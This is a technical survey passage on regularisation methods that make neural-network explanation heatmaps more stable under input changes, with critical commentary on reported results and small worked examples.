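Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability, so there is little reason to leave it out. Beyond that point, the Hessian penalty gave the most stability for the accuracy lost. At an accuracy of about 86.5 per cent, it reached a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for stronger smoothing of the activation and 0.62 for stronger weight decay. Raising the penalty weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 increased the correlation by only 0.02 and lowered accuracy by almost four points.

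Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining the three measures works best. With β = 10, a penalty weight of 0.000001 and no weight decay, the correlation was also 0.73, but the accuracy was only 85.74 per cent. This suggests that when all three are combined, most of the stability comes from the Hessian penalty and the accuracy comes from weight decay.

The Hessian norm alone did not predict how stable the explanations were. A softplus network with β = 10, a weight decay of 0.005 and no Hessian penalty had an average norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. The network in the sixth row of the table had almost twice the norm but a higher correlation, 0.73. This is likely because strong weight decay flattens the whole function, shrinking the gradient along with the Hessian. Correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, so it improves only if the Hessian shrinks faster than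 the gradient.

The measures also helped explanation methods that the bound does not directly cover. For integrated gradients, the correlation rose from 0.53 in the network without any of the measures to 0.82 in the network in the sixth row. For layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules, it rose from 0.91 to 0.98. For guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative contributions on the way back, it rose from 0.78 to 0.94. The high starting values are not necessarily a merit. Wang, Wang and colleagues, whose penalty is described below, left guided backpropagation out of their experiments because it may not be sensitive to the model it explains.

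Two features of the experiments limit what they can prove. The paper calls the altered images adversarial, but the noise was random rather than chosen to do the most damage. Some training runs were also erratic. One network reached only 64.43 per cent while its neighbours in the grid reached about 80, so differences of a point or less mean little. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against another kind of noise, which turned a few pixels fully black or white.

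### Smooth Surface Regularization

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced Smooth Surface Regularization, a penalty for networks that keep their ReLU units. It penalises the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian instead of its Frobenius norm, so it targets only the most curved direction.

Their justification is a theorem that within a distance δ of x, the gradient changes by at most δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. The theorem relies on a first-order approximation that treats the Hessian as constant throughout the neighbourhood. This approximation fails for the sine model, whose Hessian is zero at x₂ = 0. The theorem implies that the gradient doesn't change there, but the slope for x₂ swings from +2 to −2 within a distance of 0.0785. An exact bound needs the largest Hessian norm along the path between the two points. Every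 penalty computed only at the training examples has the same weakness, including the one from Dombrowski and colleagues.

Another of their theorems links the stability ratio to L, the fastest rate at which the model's output changes near x. Its proof adds the lengths of two gradients, each at most L, and divides by the distance between the inputs. That distance can be arbitrarily small, so the proof limits the total change in the explanation to 2L but doesn't limit the ratio. For example, if the sine model's ripple were 0.0005 sin(4000 x₂), the steepest slope for x₂ would still be 2, but the largest second derivative would be 8,000 instead of 80. A third theorem bounds the ratio for SmoothGrad by 2F/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the model's output never exceeds F in size.

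Since the class scores of a ReLU network have no usable second derivative, Wang and colleagues take the Hessian of the training loss. The loss turns the scores into probabilities with a smooth function, so it is curved even where the scores are linear. Its Hessian has a closed form:

H̃ = W (diag(p) − p pᵀ) Wᵀ

Here W contains the gradients of all the class scores, p is the list of class probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. H̃ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a much smaller matrix with one row and one column per class, so for CIFAR-10 the program can compute the largest eigenvalue from a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one.

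With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where w is the difference between the two classes' gradients. Training can lower it by making w smaller or by making the predictions more confident, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Neither change removes a kink or moves it away from the data. The formula is therefore closer to a penalty on the size of the gradient, weighted by the model's uncertainty, and does not measure the jumps that make a ReLU network's gradient unstable.

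The penalty still improved stability against deliberate attacks, a harder test than random noise. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the explanations of 500 images, shifting pixels by up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. One attack pushed the highest-scoring pixels down the ranking, and another steered the explanation towards a chosen target. They measured the angle between the explanations before and after each attack, and combined the results for the four strengths into one score, where 0 means no change.

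For gradient explanations, the scores for the two attacks were 0.70 and 0.72 after ordinary training, 0.55 and 0.47 after standard worst-case training, and 0.45 and 0.41 with the penalty. Training accuracy was 82.9 per cent with worst-case training and 81.2 per cent with the penalty. IG-NORM, a competing penalty on integrated gradients, achieved far better scores of 0.12 and 0.03, but its training accuracy was only 49.5 per cent, which makes it a poor benchmark for stable explanations.

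The lead over worst-case training is less secure than it looks from these scores. The two methods were about level on integrated gradients, and Wang and colleagues found that worst-case training could do much better when pixel values ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255. Their own penalty also depends on the pixel range. Changing the range from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every second derivative by 65,025, and they had to multiply the penalty by a million to compensate. A penalty weight from one paper is therefore of little use on data with a different scale.

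Increasing the penalty weight from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy from 81 to 62 per cent after 25 rounds of training. It did not reliably improve stability, and on some measures the weakest penalty was as good as the strongest.

Wang and colleagues chose to stabilise the plain gradient because integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are built from it. Their experiment on 200 ImageNet photographs supports this connection. They searched for changes to the photographs that disturbed the plain gradient of an ordinarily trained network, then computed the other explanations on the altered photographs. Integrated gradients changed nearly as much as the plain gradient, with a score of 0.80 against 0.93, while SmoothGrad changed about half as much.

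### A small gradient and a steady gradient

Penalties on the gradient's size are much older than penalties meant to stabilise explanations. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, traces them to double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 to help networks generalise to new data. In Ross's version the training objective is

L(f(x), y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(f(x), y)‖².

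Double backpropagation is named for its two backward passes. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second computes how to change the parameters so that this gradient shrinks.

Ross first used such penalties to control which features a model relies on. In a 2017 paper with Hughes and Doshi-Velez, an expert marks features that should not matter for an example, and the penalty applies only to those. On a toy dataset of small coloured images, either of two rules separated the classes, and one involved only the corner pixels. When the penalty covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty. Constraining an explanation can change what a model learns, at least when the constraint is correct.

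In 2018 Ross and Doshi-Velez applied the penalty to all features at once, as a defence against small input changes that alter the prediction. On three datasets of digit and letter images, it matched or slightly outperformed worst-case training against attacks designed for other, undefended networks. It protected less well against attacks designed for the network itself. The input gradients also looked smoother and easier to interpret, but Ross and Doshi-Velez make no quantitative claim about this, and they did not measure whether similar inputs received similar explanations.

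A linear function shows why curvature needs to be measured separately from the size of the gradient. The function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere, so its explanation never changes. Its Hessian is zero, so a curvature penalty has no effect on it. But the squared length of its gradient is 25, and a penalty on the gradient's size would push both coefficients towards zero. With squared error, independent features of variance 1 and λ = 1, the result is 1.5x₁ + 2x₂. This makes the predictions worse without making the explanation more stable, because the explanation was already constant.

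The opposite case is f(x) = 0.0001 sin(1000x). Its slope never exceeds 0.1, so the squared gradient is at most 0.01, but the slope flips from +0.1 to −0.1 over a distance of about 0.003.

A gradient penalty does remove some instability, because rapid ripples have steep slopes. Suppose the data follow the sine model and x₁ has a variance of 1. Halving the ripple with a penalty on the squared gradient takes a λ of 0.000625, which shrinks the coefficient of x₁ by less than 0.1 per cent. If the ripple is slower, sin(2x₂) instead of sin(40x₂), halving it takes a λ of 0.25, and the coefficient of x₁ falls by 20 per cent. A curvature penalty can halve either ripple without changing the coefficient of x₁. The difference between the two penalties is therefore small for fine ripples and large for broad, gentle curves.

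Double backpropagation penalises the gradient of the loss rather than the gradient of the class score. When the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, the gradient of the loss is close to zero even if the gradient of the score is large. An explanation based on the score can therefore be large and unstable on the examples where the penalty is smallest.

Ross credits Bishop with proposing a curvature penalty in 1993, which required more computation as the number of input features grew. In 2011 Rifai and colleagues made such a penalty practical to compute by adding a little random noise to the input and penalising the squared difference between the gradients at the original and noisy inputs, divided by the variance of the noise. As the noise shrinks, the average of this quantity approaches the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian. They wanted to learn useful features from unlabelled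 data, but their penalty is almost exactly the squared change in a gradient explanation under random noise.

Ross compared gradient and Hessian penalties on a problem with two features, using a network with ten hidden units. The Hessian penalty produced wider and flatter transitions between the classes, and it gave reasonable results even when it far outweighed the prediction loss. A gradient penalty of that strength made the network flatten its output in particular places, usually near the edges of the training data, where it could reduce the gradient to zero.

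## Training against the nearby input that changes the explanation most

A curvature penalty computed at a training example misses changes a short distance away, such as the reversal of the sine model's slope near x₂ = 0. Worst-case training searches the area around the example instead. Researchers first used it to protect predictions and began applying it to explanations in 2019.

### The search and the update

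Let g(x) be the explanation at x, d a measure of the difference between two explanations, and ε the radius of a small ball around x. The smoothness penalty is

Ω = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of d(g(x′), g(x)).

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program takes a training example x and computes g(x).
2. It picks a random point x′ in the ball, finds the direction in which a small move of x′ would most increase d, and takes a step that way. If x′ has left the ball, the program moves it back to the edge. It repeats this several times.
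3. It fixes x′ and adds λ d(g(x′), g(x)) to the prediction loss.
4. It computes how this total depends on the parameters θ and updates them.

The search must start at a random point because it could not move away from x′ = x. The difference there is zero, its lowest possible value, so a smooth d has zero gradient at that point.

The method is slow because a gradient explanation is already a derivative. Step 2 differentiates it again with respect to the input, and step 4 with respect to the parameters. Integrated gradients multiply the work because each integral has to be approximated with several gradients. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) used 5 or 10 per integral during the search, depending on the dataset, and 50 during the update. On MNIST, the search took 40 steps of 10 gradients each. This makes 450 gradients per image for every update, each of which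 the software has to differentiate again, while ordinary training needs one backward pass.

Even this much work does not guarantee that the search finds the worst point. In the sine model at x₂ = 0.02, the slope for x₂ is 1.39. If the search can move x₂ by up to 0.06, the largest possible change in the slope is 3.39, at x₂ = 0.0785. A search that takes small steps will find this point if it starts to the right of the training point. If it starts just to the left, it climbs to x₂ = 0, where the slope peaks at +2, and stops there with a change of only 0.61. Half of all random starts reach the true maximum, a third stop at 0.61, and the rest end at the left edge of the range, where the change is 1.45. A failed search makes the penalty too small during training and makes explanations look more stable than they are during testing. Only a mathematical guarantee can rule out this error in testing.

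### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen and colleagues did not compare two explanations directly. They computed integrated gradients of the loss along the straight line from x to x′, so the original image takes the place of the baseline. The resulting attributions, IG(x, x′), give each pixel's contribution to the change in the loss between the two images. The general objective is

L(f(x), y) + λ max over x′ of s(IG(x, x′)),

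where s measures the size of the attributions. They tried two versions. IG-NORM adds up the absolute values, which is the 1-norm:

L(f(x), y) + λ max over x′ of ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG-SUM-NORM also trains on the prediction at the altered image:

max over x′ of [ L(f(x′), y) + β ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁ ]

Here β sets the weight of the explanation term.

The general objective includes two older methods as special cases. One is ordinary worst-case training on predictions, which results when s is a plain sum and λ = 1. Integrated gradients of the loss add up to the difference in loss between the two ends of the path, so the objective becomes L(f(x), y) plus the largest value of L(f(x′), y) − L(f(x), y) in the ball. This equals the largest L(f(x′), y) in the ball. A plain sum controls explanations only weakly, because attributions of +5 and −5 cancel to zero even though their 1-norm is 10.

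Keeping only the first term in the approximation of the integral gives the other older method, double backpropagation. Each attribution is then (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) times the slope of the loss at x. If s is the square of the 1-norm and the ball is Euclidean, the largest possible value of s is ε²‖∇ₓL‖², which is the penalty double backpropagation uses.

For a one-layer model such as logistic regression, Chen and colleagues prove that the sum and the 1-norm lead to the same objective, which is not guaranteed for deeper networks. In the one-layer case, the most harmful x′ moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so the attributions are all positive and do not cancel.

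IG-NORM should protect predictions as well, because lowering its penalty limits how much the loss can rise within the ball. The 1-norm of the attributions is never smaller than the absolute value of their sum, so the penalty is at least as large as the greatest rise in the loss.

The drawback is that IG-NORM penalises steep slopes even when they are constant. Suppose we apply it to the output of the sine model at x₂ = 0 and let each feature move by up to 0.05. The largest norm is 0.10, half from x₁ and half from the ripple, although the slope for x₁ never changes. A penalty on the change in the gradient would be at most 2.83, all from the ripple.

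### Results on four image datasets

Chen and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (photographs of 17 kinds of flower). To test the explanations, they used the iterative attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, which pushes the highest-scoring pixels down the ranking without changing the predicted label. Top-k overlap is the percentage of the k highest-scoring pixels that stay in the top k after the attack, with k = 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets. Kendall's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels before and after the attack, and equals 1 when the order has not changed. "Accuracy under attack" refers to a separate attack on the predictions.

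| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Top-k overlap (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86 | 0.01 | 39.01 | 0.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Worst-case, predictions | 85.73 | 73.01 | 46.12 | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-NORM | 85.13 | 65.95 | 59.22 | 0.62 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-SUM-NORM | 85.44 | 70.26 | 72.08 | 0.67 |
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.76 | 0.00 | 8.12 | 0.50 |
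| Flower | Worst-case, predictions | 83.82 | 41.91 | 55.87 | 0.78 |
| Flower | IG-NORM | 85.29 | 24.26 | 64.68 | 0.76 |
| Flower | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35 | 47.06 | 66.33 | 0.80 |

IG-SUM-NORM beat ordinary worst-case training on both explanation measures for all four datasets. The overlap rose from 63 to 72 per cent on MNIST and from 69 to 74 per cent on the traffic signs. IG-NORM's rank correlation was slightly below that of worst-case training on both datasets in the table, so its improvement was not quite as consistent as the paper says.

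The explanation term's contribution varied widely between datasets. On Flower, worst-case training on predictions added 48 points to the overlap, and the explanation term in IG-SUM-NORM added only 10 more. On Fashion-MNIST, they added 7 and 26 points. The accuracy figures for Flower are rough because the test set has only 136 images, and the difference between ordinary training and IG-SUM-NORM is six images.

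The training didn't fully succeed even on MNIST. When it stopped, the prediction loss was about 1, but the attribution norm was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives are numerically unstable, and they found that training became more erratic as networks got deeper. These problems may explain IG-NORM's very low accuracy in the later comparison by Wang and colleagues. The test attack also gave different results on different runs because of the way graphics processors divide up the work, so Chen and colleagues ran it three times per image and kept the most damaging result.

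### Other measures of change

*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) generalised the approach to work with any smooth explanation method and any smooth measure of difference. It can also compare g(x′) with a target other than g(x), such as a heatmap drawn by an expert.

They tested two versions, both with integrated gradients from a black baseline. AAT adds the worst-case change in the explanation to the ordinary prediction loss. AdvAAT computes the prediction loss at the altered image too. Both measure this change by the correlation between the two heatmaps, which ignores their overall scale.

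On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, AAT raised the top-k overlap from 0.08 to 0.91, while accuracy fell only from 89.1 to 88.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.86, but accuracy dropped from 89.9 to 73.7 per cent. These overlaps may overstate how stable the explanations are, because the test attack took only 7 steps, with 3 restarts, and was very similar to the search used in training, which had the same settings.

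The search also needs a second derivative, and ReLU units have no useful one. Ivankay and colleagues use the second derivative of softplus for the search but still compute the explanations on the ReLU network. The measured stability depends considerably on β, the sharpness of the softplus curve. At extreme values of β, the second derivatives vanish and the search finds very little, which makes an ordinary network look stable.

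The results also depend on how the initial weights are set. On MNIST, the researchers repeated the training with different initialisation methods and attacked the plain gradient. After ordinary worst-case training, the overlap was 0.11 with one method and 0.40 with another, although accuracy was about 99 per cent both times. AAT reduced this variation but did not remove it. A lead of a few points for one training method over another therefore means little unless it holds across several initialisations.

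### Contrasting the right class with its closest rival

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, argued that some pixels should count more than others. Their first regularization term rewards the network for concentrating the correct class's attributions on a few pixels and for spreading those of the most likely wrong class evenly across the image. They reasoned that an object usually fills only a small part of a photograph.

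Their second term weights each change by the pixel's original attribution. The penalty is the full size of the change if it opposes the original attribution, and the change multiplied by the attribution if it reinforces it. For a pixel with an attribution of 0.5, a fall of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1 and a rise of 0.1 adds 0.05. For a pixel at 0.01, the same rise adds 0.001.

The derivation treats IG(x, x′) as the difference between the explanations of the two images from a common baseline, which is generally true only when the features contribute separately. For f(x) = x₁x₂, moving in a straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 1) gives attributions of (1, 0), while the explanations of those two points from a baseline of (0, 0) differ by (0.5, 0.5), which has the same total.

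Compared with IG-SUM-NORM, the overlap rose by about 9 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and by about 3 on GTSRB and Flower, and accuracy was the same or slightly higher. On MNIST, each term alone gave at least about half the gain. The search for x′ leaves out the contrastive term to save time, so x′ is not the worst case for the full penalty. Training still took as much as 20 to 25 per cent longer than Robust Attribution Regularization.

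Sarkar and colleagues also tested a much larger network on Flower, and the change of network made a bigger difference than the new penalty. The overlap after ordinary worst-case training rose from 56 per cent on the small network to 81 per cent on the larger one, and the overlap with their own method rose from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent. Other settings changed at the same time, but results from different networks are clearly not comparable.

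### Constraining predictions instead of explanations

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, wanted to avoid second derivatives. They also objected that the direct method treats the explanation at x as the correct target, even though that explanation may be full of noise. Their alternative, ATEX, constrains only predictions.

ATEX relies on the gradient being perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant. If the output doesn't change when the input moves at right angles to some direction, the gradient must point along that direction. ATEX starts from a trained network f and fine-tunes a copy of it. For each training image, it computes a SmoothGrad explanation, moves a random distance along it to a point xⁱ, and then moves a random distance at right angles to it, to a point xᵖ. It trains the copy to give xᵖ the same prediction that f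 gives xⁱ. On the sine model, a strongly smoothed explanation points almost exactly along x₁, so the sideways moves are changes in x₂, and keeping the output constant along them flattens the ripple.

Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with a softplus network with no further protection. On Fashion-MNIST, top-k overlap was 0.70 with ATEX and 0.48 without it after an attack that could shift pixels by 0.08. As the range of protection grew from 0.02 to 0.08, accuracy fell from 88.4 to 87.0 per cent. On MNIST, accuracy barely changed, but ATEX did slightly worse than the plain softplus network against one weak attack.

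ATEX samples the sideways moves at random instead of searching for the worst case. Random moves are unlikely to find the most damaging direction, because a small image has 784 pixels and a photograph has many thousands. The experiments use only small grey images and don't include Robust Attribution Regularization, so they don't show whether ATEX, which needs less computation, works as well.

### A version from 2026

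*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, published in March 2026, combines worst-case training with guidance on where the network should look. Its explanations come from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a convolutional layer by their average influence on the class score. The loss has four parts:

- the ordinary prediction loss;
- a term that keeps the prediction and the heatmap at x′ close to those at x;
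- a term that makes the heatmap resemble a greyscale copy of the image, as a cheap substitute for expert annotation;
- a term that asks for consistent predictions and heatmaps on blends of two images from the same class, and for sparse heatmaps.

The search chooses the x′ that most increases the prediction loss, not the one that most changes the heatmap. The method therefore combines worst-case training for predictions with a consistency term for explanations. It adds only 16 per cent to training time.

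The experiments used eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras. Accuracy under attack was between 42 and 98 per cent, compared with 4 to 39 per cent for ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered images was similar. The competing methods did not include plain worst-case training on predictions, which would have been the natural comparison. Removing the greyscale guidance left accuracy under attack the same or higher on six of the eight sets. The researchers did not remove the heatmap consistency term by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

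The paper gives little evidence that the explanations became more stable. It shows heatmaps for three photographs before and after an attack, but reports no overlap or correlation. Its other explanation scores measure faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted regions matter to the prediction. The greyscale target also seems questionable to me, because a black dog on a white floor would get a target that highlights the floor. Sarkar and colleagues had already raised this objection to an earlier method that trained heatmaps to resemble the image.

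In the same comparison, models trained with IG-NORM were less accurate under attack than ordinarily trained models on six of the eight sets, even though IG-NORM's penalty should limit how far the loss can rise. A likely reason is poor optimisation, which Chen and colleagues had already reported.

### Whether robust predictions and stable explanations go together

Many researchers assumed that a network with robust predictions would also have stable explanations, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues gave one reason to expect a link. The simplest attack on a prediction moves the input along the gradient, so a gradient that changes direction easily may give an attacker several routes. In their experiments, worst-case training on predictions worked better after more rounds of ATEX, though they tested it only against the one-step attack used in training.

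Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, set out to separate the two kinds of robustness. To ordinary worst-case training they added a term that measures how much the explanation changes under random noise. The term acts as a smoothness penalty when its weight is positive and rewards changes in the explanation when its weight is negative. They then attacked each network to make one image's explanation resemble another's, and measured explanation robustness by the distance that remained between the two explanations.

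For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the remaining distance was 1.27 with the positive weight, 6.91 without the extra term and 7.59 with the negative weight. Accuracy under attack was about 35 per cent in all three cases. They concluded that explanations can become more or less robust without changing how robust the predictions are. By their measure, the smoothness penalty made explanations less robust.

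That conclusion depends on the scale of the explanations. The penalty shrinks the explanations, so they are closer together before the attack. The starting distances were 3.57, 16.91 and 19.00, so the attack closed 64, 59 and 60 per cent of the gap. In relative terms, the three networks were about equally easy to manipulate. The experiment shows that the size of explanations can vary fivefold while predictions stay equally robust, but it provides little evidence about whether their pattern is stable.

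Some of the other results are hard to interpret. On Fashion-MNIST, the small network's accuracy under attack ranged from 74 to 87 per cent across the three settings, so the robustness of its predictions was not constant. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, between 63 and 70 per cent, so the attack was not working as intended.

Ivankay and colleagues provide better evidence against a strong link between stable explanations and robust predictions. On MNIST, AAT gave a top-k overlap of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for ordinary worst-case training, but its accuracy under attack was 0.0 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT gave an overlap of 0.91 but an accuracy under attack of only 0.02 per cent. With AdvAAT, which trains for both, a higher penalty weight made explanations more stable and predictions less robust. They conclude that making predictions robust helps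 stabilise explanations, but that stabilising explanations helps make predictions robust only to a limited extent.

Stable explanations don't guarantee stable predictions, or vice versa. A linear model's explanation never changes, but tiny shifts in thousands of features can still flip its prediction. The sine model's output is steady, but its explanation is unstable because its slope keeps changing.

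The link also depends on how the training method measures change in the explanation. IG-NORM adds up absolute attributions, so it penalises the steep slopes that attacks on predictions exploit. It reached 81 per cent accuracy under attack on MNIST. AAT uses a correlation, which stays the same when all the slopes grow by the same factor, so it does not penalise steep slopes.

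## Measuring the change by direction or by ranking

Most of the penalties so far measure how far an explanation moves, and that distance depends on the explanation's size. Suppose a small change in the input turns the explanation (2, 1) into (1, 2). The top feature changes, and the distance is 1.41. If training multiplies all the model's scores by 0.01, the explanations become (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.02), and the distance falls to 0.0141, but the top feature still changes. Heatmap software usually rescales an explanation before displaying it, so a user would see the same two pictures as before.

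### Shrinking the explanation

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, showed that nearly every classifier has this loophole. If the last layer is fully connected, multiplying its parameters by a positive number α multiplies every class score by α. The order of the scores stays the same, so the prediction does too, and every gradient keeps its direction. But the distance between two gradients and the norm of the Hessian both scale with α, so choosing a small α lowers curvature penalties as well.

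The prediction loss counteracts this shrinking, but less so for examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. With two classes whose scores differ by 4, the loss for a correct prediction is 0.018. Halving the scores raises it to 0.127, and dividing them by 100 raises it to 0.673, almost as high as for guessing. If the scores differ by 8, halving them raises the loss only from 0.0003 to 0.018. Part of the reduction in a distance penalty can therefore come from making a confident model less confident, which adds little to the prediction loss and won't show up in accuracy. In a small example by Joo and colleagues, a network trained to be less certain had gradients at two neighbouring points that were a small distance apart but pointed in very different directions.

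### Aligning the gradients

The cosine similarity of two explanations a and b is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (2, 1) and (1, 2) it is 0.8 at any scale. Joo and colleagues turn it into a penalty between 0 and 1:

Γ = ½ [1 − cos(∇f(x + δ), ∇f(x))]

For a small step of length ε, they show that Γ is at most about ε‖H‖ / ‖∇f(x + δ)‖, so the limit depends on the curvature relative to the size of the gradient. Lowering the curvature therefore lowers the limit only if the gradient shrinks by a smaller proportion. At the crest of the sine model's ripple, a step of 0.01 in x₂ changes the gradient from (1, 0) to (1, −0.78). Γ is then 0.11 and the limit is 0.63, and both stay the same if the model is multiplied by a constant.

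Penalising only the direction creates other problems. The gradient could keep its direction within the small region that training covers, shrink towards the edge and reverse just outside it. Joo and colleagues also found that a very strong cosine penalty could produce heatmaps that highlighted the edges in every image. These heatmaps were extremely stable but scored badly on faithfulness. The final method therefore combines direction and distance:

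L(f(x), y) + average over δ of [ λ₁ Γ + λ₂ ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ]

Here δ shifts every pixel by a random amount of up to ε. The program draws one δ per training step, so it needs no worst-case search. It also doesn't compute a second derivative with respect to the input, so it can train ReLU networks, though the experiments used softplus.

The table shows results for gradient explanations of ResNet-18. For the last column, the program starts from a blank image and reveals pixels in order of their scores, recording the probability of the correct class as it goes. The scores come from an attacked copy of the image, so a high average probability means the explanation still identified useful pixels after the attack.

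| Dataset | Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Cosine similarity under noise | Average probability after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.0 | 0.724 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hessian | 93.3 | 0.864 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance | 93.3 | 0.908 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance and cosine | 93.0 | 0.931 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 79.0 | 0.790 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | Hessian | 78.9 | 0.830 | 33.6 |
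| ImageNet-100 | Distance | 78.0 | 0.913 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Distance and cosine | 78.0 | 0.942 | 37.0 |

The distance penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement despite its loophole, probably because the prediction loss kept the scores from shrinking much. Adding the cosine term helped further on both datasets, but the fourth column favours this term because it measures almost exactly what the term trains. The last column is a more independent test, and there the cosine term added 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on ImageNet-100. The term did not help every explanation method, since for layer-wise relevance propagation on CIFAR-10 the distance penalty alone did slightly better, with 70.3 per cent against 69.7 with both terms.

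Joo and colleagues believed they were the first to test stability on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10, but Ivankay and colleagues had already used Restricted ImageNet in 2020.

### From direction to rank order

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of feature pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Between (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2), two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is 1/3. Training can't raise τ directly, because τ stays constant until two features swap ranks and then jumps.

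Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, propose cosine similarity as a substitute. They show three altered images whose explanations are all equally far from the original one, but with very different values of τ. The cosine similarities reflected those differences. Their integrated gradients regulariser (IGR) has the loss

L(f(x̃), y) + λ [1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃))],

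where x̃ is the altered image that worst-case training has already found in order to attack the prediction. The first term protects the prediction and the second the explanation.

They also prove that an altered explanation with a higher cosine similarity to the original has an expected τ at least as high. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All scores are non-negative, which is true if the explanation uses absolute values.
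- The original explanation's scores are random draws from a positive distribution.
- A series of steps leads from the more similar altered explanation to the less similar one. Each step swaps two scores or shrinks one, and none brings the explanation closer in direction to the original.

The third assumption is hard to check. In simulations with up to ten features, Wang and Kong found such a series at least 80 per cent of the time, but an image has hundreds or thousands of features.

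The theorem also concerns averages, and individual explanations can behave differently. If the original scores are (10, 3, 2, 1), then (10, 1, 2, 3) has a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a τ of 0. The scores (4, 3, 2, 1) have a lower cosine similarity, 0.92, but a τ of 1 because their order is unchanged. Large scores dominate the cosine, so reordering the small ones barely changes it.

Ivankay and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting each explanation's average score. Wang and Kong object that it can swing between 1 and −1 when all the scores are nearly equal, but sometimes that swing is correct. For example, if (1.01, 1.00, 0.99) changes to (0.99, 1.00, 1.01), the ranking reverses completely. Pearson's correlation and Kendall's τ are both −1, but the cosine similarity is above 0.999.

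Their account of how IGR works, by keeping the same ReLU units active, is more convincing. For a one-layer network with random weights, they show that the cosine similarity between the two explanations is approximately

P(active for both images) / √( P(active for x) × P(active for x̃) ),

where P is the probability for a single unit. The ratio reaches 1 when the same units are active for both images. It was higher with IGR in all their experiments, which combined it with three kinds of worst-case training.

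The gains in stability were less consistent. IGR worked best with TRADES, a kind of worst-case training that also penalises differences between the predictions for the original and altered images. Adding IGR to TRADES raised τ from 0.21 to 0.45 on MNIST and from 0.26 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10. Adding it to standard worst-case training lowered τ from 0.18 to 0.16 on MNIST, although the paper reports improvements throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, the same combination raised τ from 0.15 to 0.38 but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 89.75 to 80.98 per cent.

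Wang and Kong also added the correlation penalty to TRADES and obtained values of 0.43, 0.58 and 0.52 on the three datasets. Cosine therefore performed better than correlation in practice, but its gains were large only on small grey images.

### Protecting the top features

Many users never see a full ranking. A lender may give a rejected applicant only the three main reasons, so the order of the other features doesn't matter. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that distance can be very misleading in such cases. In one of their examples, an altered heatmap kept 92 per cent of the original's top 50 pixels, while another that was closer to the original by distance kept only 36 per cent.

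Their method, R2ET, protects the boundary between the top k features and the rest. If Iᵢ is the score of a top feature and Iⱼ the score of any other, the gap between them is Iᵢ − Iⱼ. The two features swap places when the gap becomes negative. Chen and colleagues want the average gap in the neighbourhood of x to be large. Measuring it directly takes many gradients per example, so they derive a lower bound, the gap at x minus a term that grows with the curvature. This leads to the loss

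L(f(x), y) − λ₁ × (sum of all gaps between a top-k feature and another) + λ₂ ‖H‖.

With n features, the sum of the gaps gives each top-k score a weight of n − k and every other score a weight of −k. For the scores (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) and k = 1, the gaps are 0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, the same as 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.1. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves an ordinary Hessian penalty. The gap term also discourages shrinking the scores, because smaller scores have smaller gaps.

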